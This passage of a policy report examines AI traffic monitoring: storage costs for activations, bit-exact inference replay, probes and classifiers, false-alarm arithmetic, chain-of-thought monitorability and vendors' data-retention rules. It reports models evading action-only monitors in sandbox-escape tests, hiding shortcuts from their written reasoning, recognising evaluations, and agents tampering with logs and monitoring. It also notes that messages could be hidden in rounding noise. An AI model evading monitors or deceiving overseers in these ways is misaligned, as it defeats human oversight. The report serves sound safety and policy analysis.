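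The cheapest choice is to run probes while the model works and keep only their scores. Here is what each option would cost for Google's May volume, again using Kimi K2's dimensions and disks at $20 per terabyte:

| What the operator keeps | Bytes per token | One trillion tokens | One month of Google | Disks for that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 | 4 TB | 12,800 TB | $0.3 million |
| Ten probe scores of two bytes each | 20 | 20 TB | 64,000 TB | $1.3 million |
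| One layer | 14,336 | 14,300 TB | 46 million TB | $0.9 billion |
| All 61 layers | 874,496 | 874,000 TB | 2.8 billion TB | $56 billion |

An operator that kept only the highest score in each request would need almost no storage, but the old scores would not help investigators who later learned they should have looked for a different pattern.

Keeping all layers for a random 1% of Google's requests would still need about $560 million of disks a month, and this too would probably miss failures as rare as the break-ins in Anthropic's test runs. It makes more sense to save activations only for requests that a classifier or probe has flagged, though this again depends on knowing what to flag.

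### Computing the activations again

With replay, an operator can keep only the text and the weights, and recompute the activations of any request that turns out to matter. The weights take little space because one copy is enough for every request a model version handled. Kimi K2 has a trillion weights at one byte each, so a copy takes about 1 TB. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, mostly stored in four bits, so a copy takes roughly 1.4 TB. A thousand archived versions of that size would need about $28,000 of disks.

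The operator would have to keep weights it might otherwise delete, and protect them from theft. It would also need the complete prompt, because a missing system prompt or image would change the activations of everything after it.

Recomputing is quick for a single case because the model can read the recorded output along with the prompt instead of generating it again token by token. At the speed Goodfire reached, one eight-GPU machine could reread a million-token agent run in a little over a minute. Rereading a month of Google's traffic within a month, however, would keep nearly 90,000 such machines busy, or about 700,000 GPUs. Recomputation therefore suits an investigation that already has a suspect request or a short list of them. To search a whole archive for something new, an operator would have to start with the text or with saved probe scores.

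### Why a repeat run can differ

A repeated run may not give exactly the same activations. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the second 0.4, and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

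Each number in a layer may be the sum of thousands of products. A GPU splits the work among many parallel units and then combines their partial sums. The chip's circuits fix part of the order of addition, and the software chooses the rest based on the size of the calculation, which depends partly on how many requests the server is handling together (the batch size). The woman's question to ChatGPT about her medicines might therefore produce slightly different activations at a busy hour than at a quiet one.

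These differences are usually tiny, but they can grow as the model generates an answer. If two candidates for the next token are almost tied, rounding can determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Feeding the recorded answer back into the model avoids this. The recomputed activations will be close to the originals, which is probably good enough for a researcher who wants to know why an agent ignored a warning.

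It isn't good enough for an outsider who suspects the operator of falsifying the record. A small mismatch could come from rounding or from the operator running altered software. An operator could also hide messages in choices that look like rounding noise.

### Repeating a run bit for bit

Cankaya (2026) set out to solve this problem in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and wanted a method that rival states could use to check each other.

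Cankaya rented several types of NVIDIA GPU and ran models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families. The tests used unmodified versions of two popular open-source packages, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without the slower settings that force repeatable results. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. Cankaya ran the same tokens repeatedly, changing one condition at a time, and compared internal values or the probabilities the models gave to possible next tokens.

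Under fixed conditions, almost every model gave bit-for-bit identical results, and different physical cards of the same type also matched. The number of other requests in the batch could affect the results, but their content did not. When the models were processing prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, batch size had no effect either, though it could still affect the results when they were generating text. Changing the hardware or software had clearer effects. Moving from NVIDIA's A100 chip to the newer H100 changed the results, and one major update to NVIDIA's software shifted the activations by 1% to 5%.

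Only Kimi K2 Thinking, the model Goodfire had used for its harvest, failed to repeat exactly. Cankaya traced the problem to the routine that unpacks the model's compressed 4-bit weights. In that routine, parallel units add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so no record of the settings can reproduce the order. A small Qwen model showed the same fault with one routine but repeated exactly with another, so operators can avoid the problem by choosing different software.

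For an exact repeat, an operator has to record five things besides the text:

- the type of chip;
- the exact weights, in the compressed format the service used;
- how the operator divided the model among chips, both for reading the prompt and for writing the answer;
- the version of every relevant piece of software, including custom routines;
- the batch size at every step.

The first four rarely change, so one entry can cover millions of requests. The batch size changes constantly, but it is one small number per step, shared by all the requests in the batch. If the server mixes reading and writing in the same step, the log must also give each request's length and whether it was at the reading or writing stage. To reproduce the choice of words as well, the operator would need the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice is.

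Operators could instead use routines that give the same answer at any batch size. Cankaya cites an earlier version by Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, that processed about 20% fewer tokens per second. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the routines in its V4 models. Recording the batch size avoids even that overhead, because the operator doesn't have to change its software. But the experiments used rented machines and open-source software, so a large commercial service with custom routines would still have to test whether repeating a run gives the same result.

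An exact repeat normally needs the same kind of chip, which could be a problem for an archive that outlives its hardware. Cankaya's second experiment suggests that an ordinary processor could be used instead, running a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips. For Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion weights, the program predicted every bit of one type of layer component on four chips. For the A100, it also matched all 71 million values in an attention component and reproduced complete passes through the model on short inputs.

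The program failed only on very short prompts on the H100, where NVIDIA's library sometimes switched to an undocumented routine, and about 38% of the values in one step differed. The program also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models, though Cankaya found that they need no new kinds of arithmetic.

Imitating a chip in software is slow, so this method suits spot checks. Cankaya estimates that rechecking 3,200 requests a day, each 6,000 tokens long, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take about three server processors for the basic arithmetic. Imitating the order of the additions as well would take at least ten times as many. If one record in a thousand were false, a sample of that size would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

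Such checks don't require the operator to keep the original activations, which Cankaya calls infeasible to store. The operator can save a cryptographic fingerprint of one list of numbers from the last layer, taken at the end of a long request. A common type of fingerprint takes 32 bytes. Those numbers depend on nearly all the earlier computation, so an investigator who repeats the run and gets the same fingerprint has strong evidence that the model, the text and the recorded settings are genuine. This works only if the run can be repeated exactly.

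## How recorded traffic is read: classifiers, probes and human reviewers

Software reads nearly all recorded AI traffic, and people see only a small selection because there is too much for them to read. Someone who reads 250 words a minute full time gets through about 2.4 million words a month. In spring 2026, Google's products handled tokens equal to about 2.4 quadrillion words each month, which would take a billion such readers. What a monitoring system catches, and whose conversations its staff read, depends mostly on how conversations are selected for human review.

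### From the first scan to a decision

A typical system filters traffic in stages. A program that needs little computing power scans everything, and a model that needs more reads whatever the scan picks out. Other software compares the results across sessions and accounts, because a request that means little alone may matter as one of fifty. A person then reviews what is left and decides what to do, such as warning the customer or closing the account. Software usually blocks answers without waiting for a person, since users expect a reply within seconds.

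OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a funnel for agents the company runs internally. Probes read the activations first, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation, and then people respond.

A monitoring system can only flag the activity it covers. Two researchers, from METR and the safety group Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system in 2026. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. When they started, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

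Traffic can also be read long after the event, as when Anthropic searched its stored transcripts for break-ins. Such a search need not be fast, but it comes too late to stop an agent that does its damage within an hour, as Mythos 5 did with its malicious package.

### How a probe scores activations

The cheapest scan reuses work that the model has already done. The activations for each token contain information about the subject of the text, and a linear probe condenses them into one score:

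z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the *a*'s are the activations, the *w*'s are the probe's own weights, and *b* is a constant that raises or lowers every score. A standard formula, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns the score into a probability. Suppose a toy model has three activations per token, and the probe's weights are 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, with *b* at −2. A token with activations 2, −1 and 0.5 gets a score of −0.9, which means a 29% chance of harm. A token with activations 4, 1 and −0.5 gets a score of 1.7, which means an 85% chance.

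*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the probe that Anthropic built to catch requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe reads the activations of every layer, because versions that read fewer layers let more attacks through. The researchers trained it on conversations that a larger classifier had scored for harmfulness.

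Those scores apply to a whole conversation, but the probe has to score the answer while the model is still writing it. Two conversations might open with the same chemistry homework before one turns to weapons. Ordinary training would lead the probe to assign the shared opening a 50% chance of harm. Anthropic's method gives most weight to the tokens the probe scores highest, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless and raise its score later. The method also penalizes confident false alarms heavily, because one flag cuts off the rest of an answer. Averaging scores over 16 tokens keeps a single odd word from triggering a flag.

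In live use, the probe keeps a single number, a running average, and updates it with each token. The system can then discard the activations, so live probing needs no archive. An operator could probe the traffic of customers with zero data retention and store nothing unless a score crossed the threshold.

A probe can only detect a pattern chosen in advance. It also needs the model's activations, which customers who reach a model over the internet never receive. An employer therefore can't probe its own staff's use of Claude and can only run a classifier on the text.

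Still, probes require so few operations that a large operator has little reason not to use them. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

### What deployed systems cost and how often they are wrong

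Anthropic has published more about its error rates than most companies. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced its basic method. The company writes a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden content, has a model generate example conversations from it, and trains classifiers on them. In that system, one classifier checked the prompt and another checked the answer. Together they increased the computation required by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

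Checking questions and answers separately left gaps, because an answer can look harmless to a program that reads only the answer. Anthropic then tried a single classifier that reads both, and later looked for ways to make it cheaper to run. Testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions past each version. Cunningham and colleagues say an attack exposes a serious gap if it draws answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

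| Design | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | Serious gaps per 100,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The cheapest design, built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, runs a probe on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's. Anthropic measured the design's refusal rate by running it in the background on a month of real traffic from December 2025. If the 23% overhead reported in 2025 is a fair baseline, this design adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model.

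The savings are better established than the gains in security. The oldest design had 13 serious gaps and the newest had one, after about 1,736 hours of attacks and 198,000 attempts. With counts this small, luck could easily change how the three newer designs rank.

The published figures also omit the share of real dangerous conversations the system catches, which matters most to anyone relying on it. Nobody knows how many passed unflagged. The nearest substitute is a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, with the probe set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, though the paper says this figure may be too low. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so its false alarms disproportionately affect researchers and students.

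Google also uses probes in its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) covers cyberattacks and finds that probes which work on short prompts can fail on long ones, where a brief harmful passage is easily lost among harmless text. According to *AI safety at the frontier: paper highlights of January 2026*, a research round-up on the forum LessWrong, known attacks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google tried. The round-up describes cyberattacks as the harder field. One likely reason is that defenders and attackers make similar requests. The round-up also notes that both companies' papers are about misuse by people, and that neither tests whether training might teach a model to evade the probe.

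### A thousand dangerous conversations in a billion

A scan with low error rates in the laboratory can still produce mostly false alarms when dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose people hold a billion conversations with AI systems each day, and 1,000 of them are dangerous. A scan that catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, close to the rates Anthropic's probe achieved in its test, would flag 990 dangerous conversations and 999,999 harmless ones. Only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

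Checking the flagged conversations a second time removes most of the false alarms if the second check makes its mistakes independently of the first. With the same error rates, it would keep 980 of the 990 dangerous conversations and about 1,000 of the million harmless ones, so about half of the remaining flags would be right. The table shows the staffing needed if a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and works eight hours a day.

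| Method | Dangerous conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scan | 990 | 1,000,000 | 10,400 |
| Scan plus an independent check | 980 | 1,000 | 21 |
| Scan plus a check that repeats a tenth of its false alarms | 980 | 100,000 | 1,050 |

The last row is probably more realistic than the one above it. Any program that has learned to detect questions about lethal doses will flag a pharmacology student's question about them, and a second program will flag it for the same reason. Companies also tend to train the two programs on similar examples. Cunningham and colleagues found that the rankings of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, which is why combining the probe with a classifier worked well. But they trained the probe on another classifier's scores, and its mistakes only had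 to be more independent than those of a second, nearly identical classifier.

A later check can't recover what the scan missed, so operators set the scan to flag generously and rely on the next stage to clear most of the flags. At Anthropic's rates, a billion conversations a day would produce 55 million escalations and 500,000 refusals. The company has not published how many of the refused queries were dangerous, so its 0.05% refusal rate is not a false-alarm rate. If dangerous queries were as rare as in this example, though, nearly all of the 500,000 refusals would be mistakes. The system also covers only one family of weapons, and separate classifiers for fraud, hacking and child abuse would add their own false alarms.

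How much this matters depends on what a flag leads to. A student who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or look it up elsewhere. If every flag meant that an employee read the conversation, 500,000 people a day would lose their privacy, most of them for nothing. A police visit would require far stronger evidence than a refusal or an employee's review.

Flags are also more likely to be correct when the offence is common. If a million of the billion conversations were attempts at fraud, the same scan would catch 990,000 of them and raise 999,000 false alarms, so about half of its flags would be correct before human review. A system that its supporters justify by the threat of engineered pandemics will therefore tend to be much better at finding scams, and once it exists there will be pressure to use it for that purpose.

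### Adding up flags and grouping conversations

Operators can reduce false alarms by judging accounts instead of single conversations. Someone who has 100 harmless conversations a month, each with a 0.1% chance of a false flag, has about a one in 6,600 chance of getting three or more false flags. If the scan catches 99% of dangerous requests, someone who makes five will almost certainly get at least three flags. The operator needs to keep only a count of flags for each account, not the text of the conversations.

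This calculation also assumes that false flags are independent of one another, but some users get far more of them than others. A toxicologist who asks about poisons every week accumulates them, while most people never get one. An account total therefore works best when the operator knows the customer's occupation, which requires collecting more information about customers. Counting by account also fails when a user spreads the work over many accounts, as the hacktivist with stolen keys did.

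Other tools group conversations by content, regardless of who had them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Anthropic's version in *Clio*. It works in four steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation, including what the user wanted done, and has instructions to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers and puts similar ones in the same group.
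3. A model writes a title and description for each group. The system drops groups that contain too few users or conversations, and another model checks the descriptions for private information.
4. Software arranges the groups from broad subjects down to narrow ones, and staff browse the result.

This lets an analyst learn, without seeing anyone's application, that many people ask for help with job applications. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations, Clio reproduced the known mix of topics with about 94% accuracy. Clio has also exposed abuse. One group was a network of automated accounts that used similarly structured prompts to write spam for search engines. Although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, the pattern did, and the company removed the accounts.

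That case shows that the company can trace a summary back to individuals when it wants to. Clio protects users from curious analysts, but the software has to process every conversation it summarises, so the provider must have the text in readable form during processing. The minimum group size, which protects privacy, also makes Clio a poor tool for finding the rarest dangers. If the 1,000 dangerous conversations in the example had little in common, they would fall into groups too small to appear or be absorbed into large harmless ones. Clio is better suited to detecting coordinated campaigns and studying questions about society, such as which occupations use AI most.

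Human reviewers come last and settle the cases that the software can't. They can recognize that a "murder plan" is the plot of a novel, or that a request for malware comes from a university course. But they have little time and see only what the software selected, often with the software's explanation attached. That explanation can mislead them, and a hurried reviewer could easily accept a model's claim that its targets are simulated, as Anthropic's monitor did with Mythos 5.

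### What the written reasoning adds

An agent's actions often have several possible explanations. If it deletes a folder of logs, it may be freeing disk space or hiding a mistake. A monitor that can also read the agent's chain of thought may find the reason stated there. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the term "monitorability" for how well observers can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. For current agents, much of that depends on the written reasoning.

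Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity "fragile" in 2025 and asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect it. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training accident that illustrates the problem. A penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The drop in discussion alone might have looked like better behaviour.

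This makes it harder to act on recorded reasoning. The obvious use for records of bad behaviour is to train the next model not to repeat it. But if the penalty depends on what the model wrote in its reasoning, training may remove the written evidence and leave the behaviour. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise the content of reasoning. A company can still use flags to block actions or start an investigation, as long as it doesn't use those flags in training.

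Avoiding this mistake may not be enough. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that make written reasoning less useful to a monitor. One is solving problems without writing the steps down, which improves with some design changes and as models get better at predicting text. The other is controlling what the reasoning contains, which can increase with reinforcement learning or with training on text written by other models. The paper calls these abilities imperfect proxies but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way. If that is right, monitoring becomes harder partly as a side effect of ordinary progress, and a company could prevent this only by giving up some of that progress or finding another way to train.

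People were already arguing about this because of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers said the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote both the company's November study and the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to report such changes.

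The best outside measurements are in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main results.

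AISI first measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about six minutes. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the same student about 40 minutes. These results suggest that a moderately complex plan no longer has to appear in the text a model writes.

The institute also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Newer models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly instructed to do this, the results don't show how often they would do it unprompted.

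In another experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model AISI tested, identified only by the code name DERWENT, reached 32%.

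The 45% leaves out the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If the model refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about one run in six there ended in an undetected escape. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Still, the experiment is a reason for caution about protecting privacy by logging tool calls without the reasoning, because a monitor that reads only actions is getting weaker.

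Models also seem to take account of being watched. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. This makes it harder to know how well any monitor works, because companies measure catch rates in tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better or explain itself more carefully than it does for customers.

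Written reasoning is still useful for monitoring. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to alter their own logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. According to 凤凰网科技, the agents' reasoning still showed what they were doing in those cases. METR found no evidence that an agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. AISI expects monitoring to work best when a harmful act is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

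### Translating activations into text

If models do more of their thinking without writing it down, monitors will have to look at the activations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the insides of models, has changed its priorities over the past year. The team had long hoped to explain neural networks completely. It now gives priority to work that can improve safety within about 18 months, including monitors that read activations. One of its concerns is that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

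Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are meant to reveal things in a model's activations that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe tests for one thing chosen in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method, which starts with two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe a list of activations in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so the description has to carry useful information.

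The method helped Anthropic examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't write this in its reasoning, and the researchers confirmed the findings with other methods. In a separate test, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents with the descriptions did better than those without them, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

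But nothing in the training directly requires a description to be true or even readable, which helps explain why some descriptions make false claims. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools like these in production, but says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, a description is better treated as a lead to check against the transcript than as evidence of what a model intended.

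The computing they require will also limit their use. The part that writes the descriptions is as large as the model it describes, so a 100-token description of one token's activations takes roughly as much computing as 100 tokens of the model's own output. An operator could do this for moments that a probe had flagged in suspicious conversations, but not for every token.

These translations create their own privacy problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions can reveal a user's gender or occupation when the model has inferred it from context. A reviewer checking whether an agent was deceptive could therefore learn something about the user that isn't stated in the prompt or the answer. If a company promises only to restrict access to prompts and outputs, that promise would not cover the descriptions.

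## How long prompts are kept now, and in whose hands

Software can find misuse spread over several weeks only if somebody stores several weeks of requests. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and their business customers argued over who should hold them. Consumers had little part in the argument, because the companies already keep their chats. These were the usual periods in December 2026:

| Kind of use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
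|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| Business software, default terms | 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Business software with zero data retention (ZDR) | No storage after processing, with exceptions | No storage after processing, with exceptions |
| Strongest models, for customers who had ZDR | 30 days, unless the customer has a temporary exemption or stores the data itself | As above, but OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from individual customers |
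| Content flagged as possible misuse | Up to two years | Longer than 30 days if OpenAI considers it necessary to prevent harm |

The two-year limit comes from Anthropic's general policy, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. *Security & governance*, a guide for executives considering Claude, gives 30 days as the normal retention period for Anthropic's commercial customers. But conversations in the company's Team and Enterprise chat products stay until a user deletes them. Since 2025, consumers who let Anthropic train on their chats have agreed to storage for up to five years. In 2025, Google's Gemini app deleted chats after 18 months by default, but kept chats for up to three years if reviewers had read them.

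### What zero data retention leaves out

Businesses need approval for zero data retention, and the contract has more exceptions than its name suggests. OpenAI's developer documentation sets out several:

- OpenAI keeps images that a classifier flags as child sexual abuse material. US law requires companies to report such material and preserve what they reported for a year.
- Some features need storage to work. Hosted agents, uploaded files, large batches of requests and custom training jobs can leave content on OpenAI's servers, often until the customer deletes it.
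- OpenAI keeps spoken answers for an hour so that a conversation can continue, and the results of jobs running in the background for about ten minutes.
- OpenAI can tell a customer in writing that ZDR no longer applies to certain models, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep the content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it.

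The exception for hosted agents is probably the easiest to overlook. A bank with a zero data retention (ZDR) contract could still leave months of an agent's work on OpenAI's servers if its programmers used the hosted service instead of running the agent's software themselves. Much of that material could belong to the bank's clients.

ZDR also doesn't stop software from reading traffic as it passes. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this monitoring has a "significant compute cost". OpenAI announced no exception for ZDR customers. Anthropic also runs live classifiers on traffic from customers whose prompts it doesn't store.

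### Anthropic's rule of 9 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for 30 days. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic lists the models subject to the rule in *Covered Models*, and added versions 5.1 on 31 August and 5.2 on 9 November. Older and weaker models stayed under their existing terms.

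The rule changed little for most customers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the rule affects only organisations that had zero data retention (ZDR), since Anthropic already stored everyone else's conversations. Those organisations could keep ZDR for older models and turn on retention in a separate workspace for the new ones. Customers who reached the new models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud also had to turn on retention, but the text stayed with Amazon or Google.

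By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after software flags something, and every access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the text automatically after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Elsewhere Anthropic describes 30 days as the minimum, so customers cannot rely on it as an upper limit.

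One of Anthropic's reasons for keeping prompts was an attack called best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request. If each variation has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one of 300 will is 95%. But counting each account's blocked requests would also expose this attack, without storing any text. Anthropic's other examples, state espionage and data extortion, are better reasons to keep the text, because the individual requests may look ordinary and never trigger a block.

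Some customers refused. Microsoft restricted internal use of Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning with puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have meant handing over its private questions. A leaked question is useless for testing because a model could learn the answer in training. Anthropic promised not to train on business data without permission, but the foundation would have had to rely on that promise.

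In its August risk report, Anthropic had predicted that customers used to zero data retention (ZDR) would dislike the rule and that the company might lose business, especially if rivals kept offering the old terms. It still called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

### Two offers to leave the text with the customer

OpenAI did not follow Anthropic in requiring data logs. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a safety system it was testing with early customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some risks become visible only over many interactions, but thought software could find them without giving the company access to the text. The prompts would stay on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would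 store the prompts itself, encrypted with keys only the customer held.

The next day Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its own rule, and on 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). The 30-day requirement stays, but customers can store the data in their own accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic had consulted more than 100 customers, including members of a group of security chiefs at the largest US banks. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the group's president, Scott DePasquale, said the banks wanted to know who would hold the data and the keys, what the software could access, and when a human could look at the data.

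Customers can choose any of EFS's three parts: storage in their own account, their own encryption keys, and fully automated review. A company that only moves its logs to its own account has less protection than the programme's name implies. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and moving the data. These charges should be small for most companies. OpenAI's heaviest internal user gets through 400 gigabytes of text in a month. Storing that much would cost roughly $9 a month at a typical list price, and copying all of it out of the cloud would cost about $36 each time.

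EFS was not ready in September, so Anthropic gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable in the meantime for their internal business applications. For those customers, it suspended the monitoring it had called essential a few weeks earlier and relied on live checks. Anthropic may have judged that large, regulated companies were unlikely to misuse the model. Stolen keys would still be a danger, and that danger was one of its reasons for storing the data. The exemption suggests that commercial pressure had some influence, though Anthropic can withdraw the exemption after misuse.

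Both systems had reached customers by December. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that EFS entered public beta in late November, and Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) describes its deployment to the first customers. Anthropic's own servers still retain nothing under EFS, which *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) presents as a way to maintain zero retention. But a bank using EFS now stores a month of prompts that the provider would have deleted at once under the bank's old contract. Thieves and courts may therefore obtain those prompts.

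OpenAI had planned to begin the wider release of Private Safety Processing and publish a technical white paper in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* treated that paper as the real test of the idea. By November, OpenAI's documentation listed ZDR with Private Safety Processing among its data controls and referred customers to the finished white paper. To use the system, customers must set up storage they control and meet further technical requirements. Neither OpenAI's system nor Anthropic's covers consumer chatbot users.

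OpenAI can require that a customer's text be kept in encrypted logs on servers that OpenAI manages, an arrangement now called Private Retention (formerly "Eyes Off"). OpenAI's staff may read these logs only if the law requires it. According to the rules for one of OpenAI's services, the logs may hold flagged content and a sample of other requests. In August, OpenAI had described storage encrypted with keys that its staff did not possess. An exception for legally required human review makes sense only if OpenAI has some way to open the logs, so customers should ask who holds the keys before they treat the two arrangements as equivalent.

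### One suspicious pattern under three designs

Suppose a thief steals a bank's access key for an AI service. On Monday the thief asks about weaknesses in the bank's software, on Wednesday about remote access, and on Friday about what security tools can detect. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, used a similar example to explain why single prompts are not enough. The table shows what happens to the three requests under each design, assuming that the bank has turned on every option in EFS.

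| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing with customer storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | With Anthropic, or with the cloud company that hosts the model | In the bank's own cloud account | On infrastructure the bank controls |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the host, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The bank | The bank |
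| Which software compares the requests | Anthropic's | Anthropic's | OpenAI's |
| Who gets the alert | Anthropic | The bank | The bank gets all of it, OpenAI only its category and severity |
| Who investigates | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The bank's security staff | The bank, while OpenAI decides whether to restrict the account |

If the theft is real, the bank's staff are well placed to deal with it, because they know which employee normally uses the key and can cancel it immediately. Anthropic's reviewers would have to infer from the text that an accountant was unlikely to ask such questions. But if the bank's staff overlook the alert, OpenAI can still act on the category and severity it receives. Anthropic didn't say in its September announcement whether it would receive any signal of its own under EFS, though it did say that its enforcement systems would continue to cover all traffic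 under the temporary ZDR exemption.

If the bank hired security testers to attack its systems, all three questions are legitimate and the alarm is false. Under the June rule, one of Anthropic's reviewers reads the conversation and can clear it. Under EFS, the bank's staff clear it without showing it to anyone else. With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI may see only a label such as "cyberattack, severe" and has to decide what to do without reading the prompts. The bank can appeal by sharing them, but innocent customers would then have to give up some privacy to clear themselves. When the offence is rare, most customers flagged by software will be innocent.

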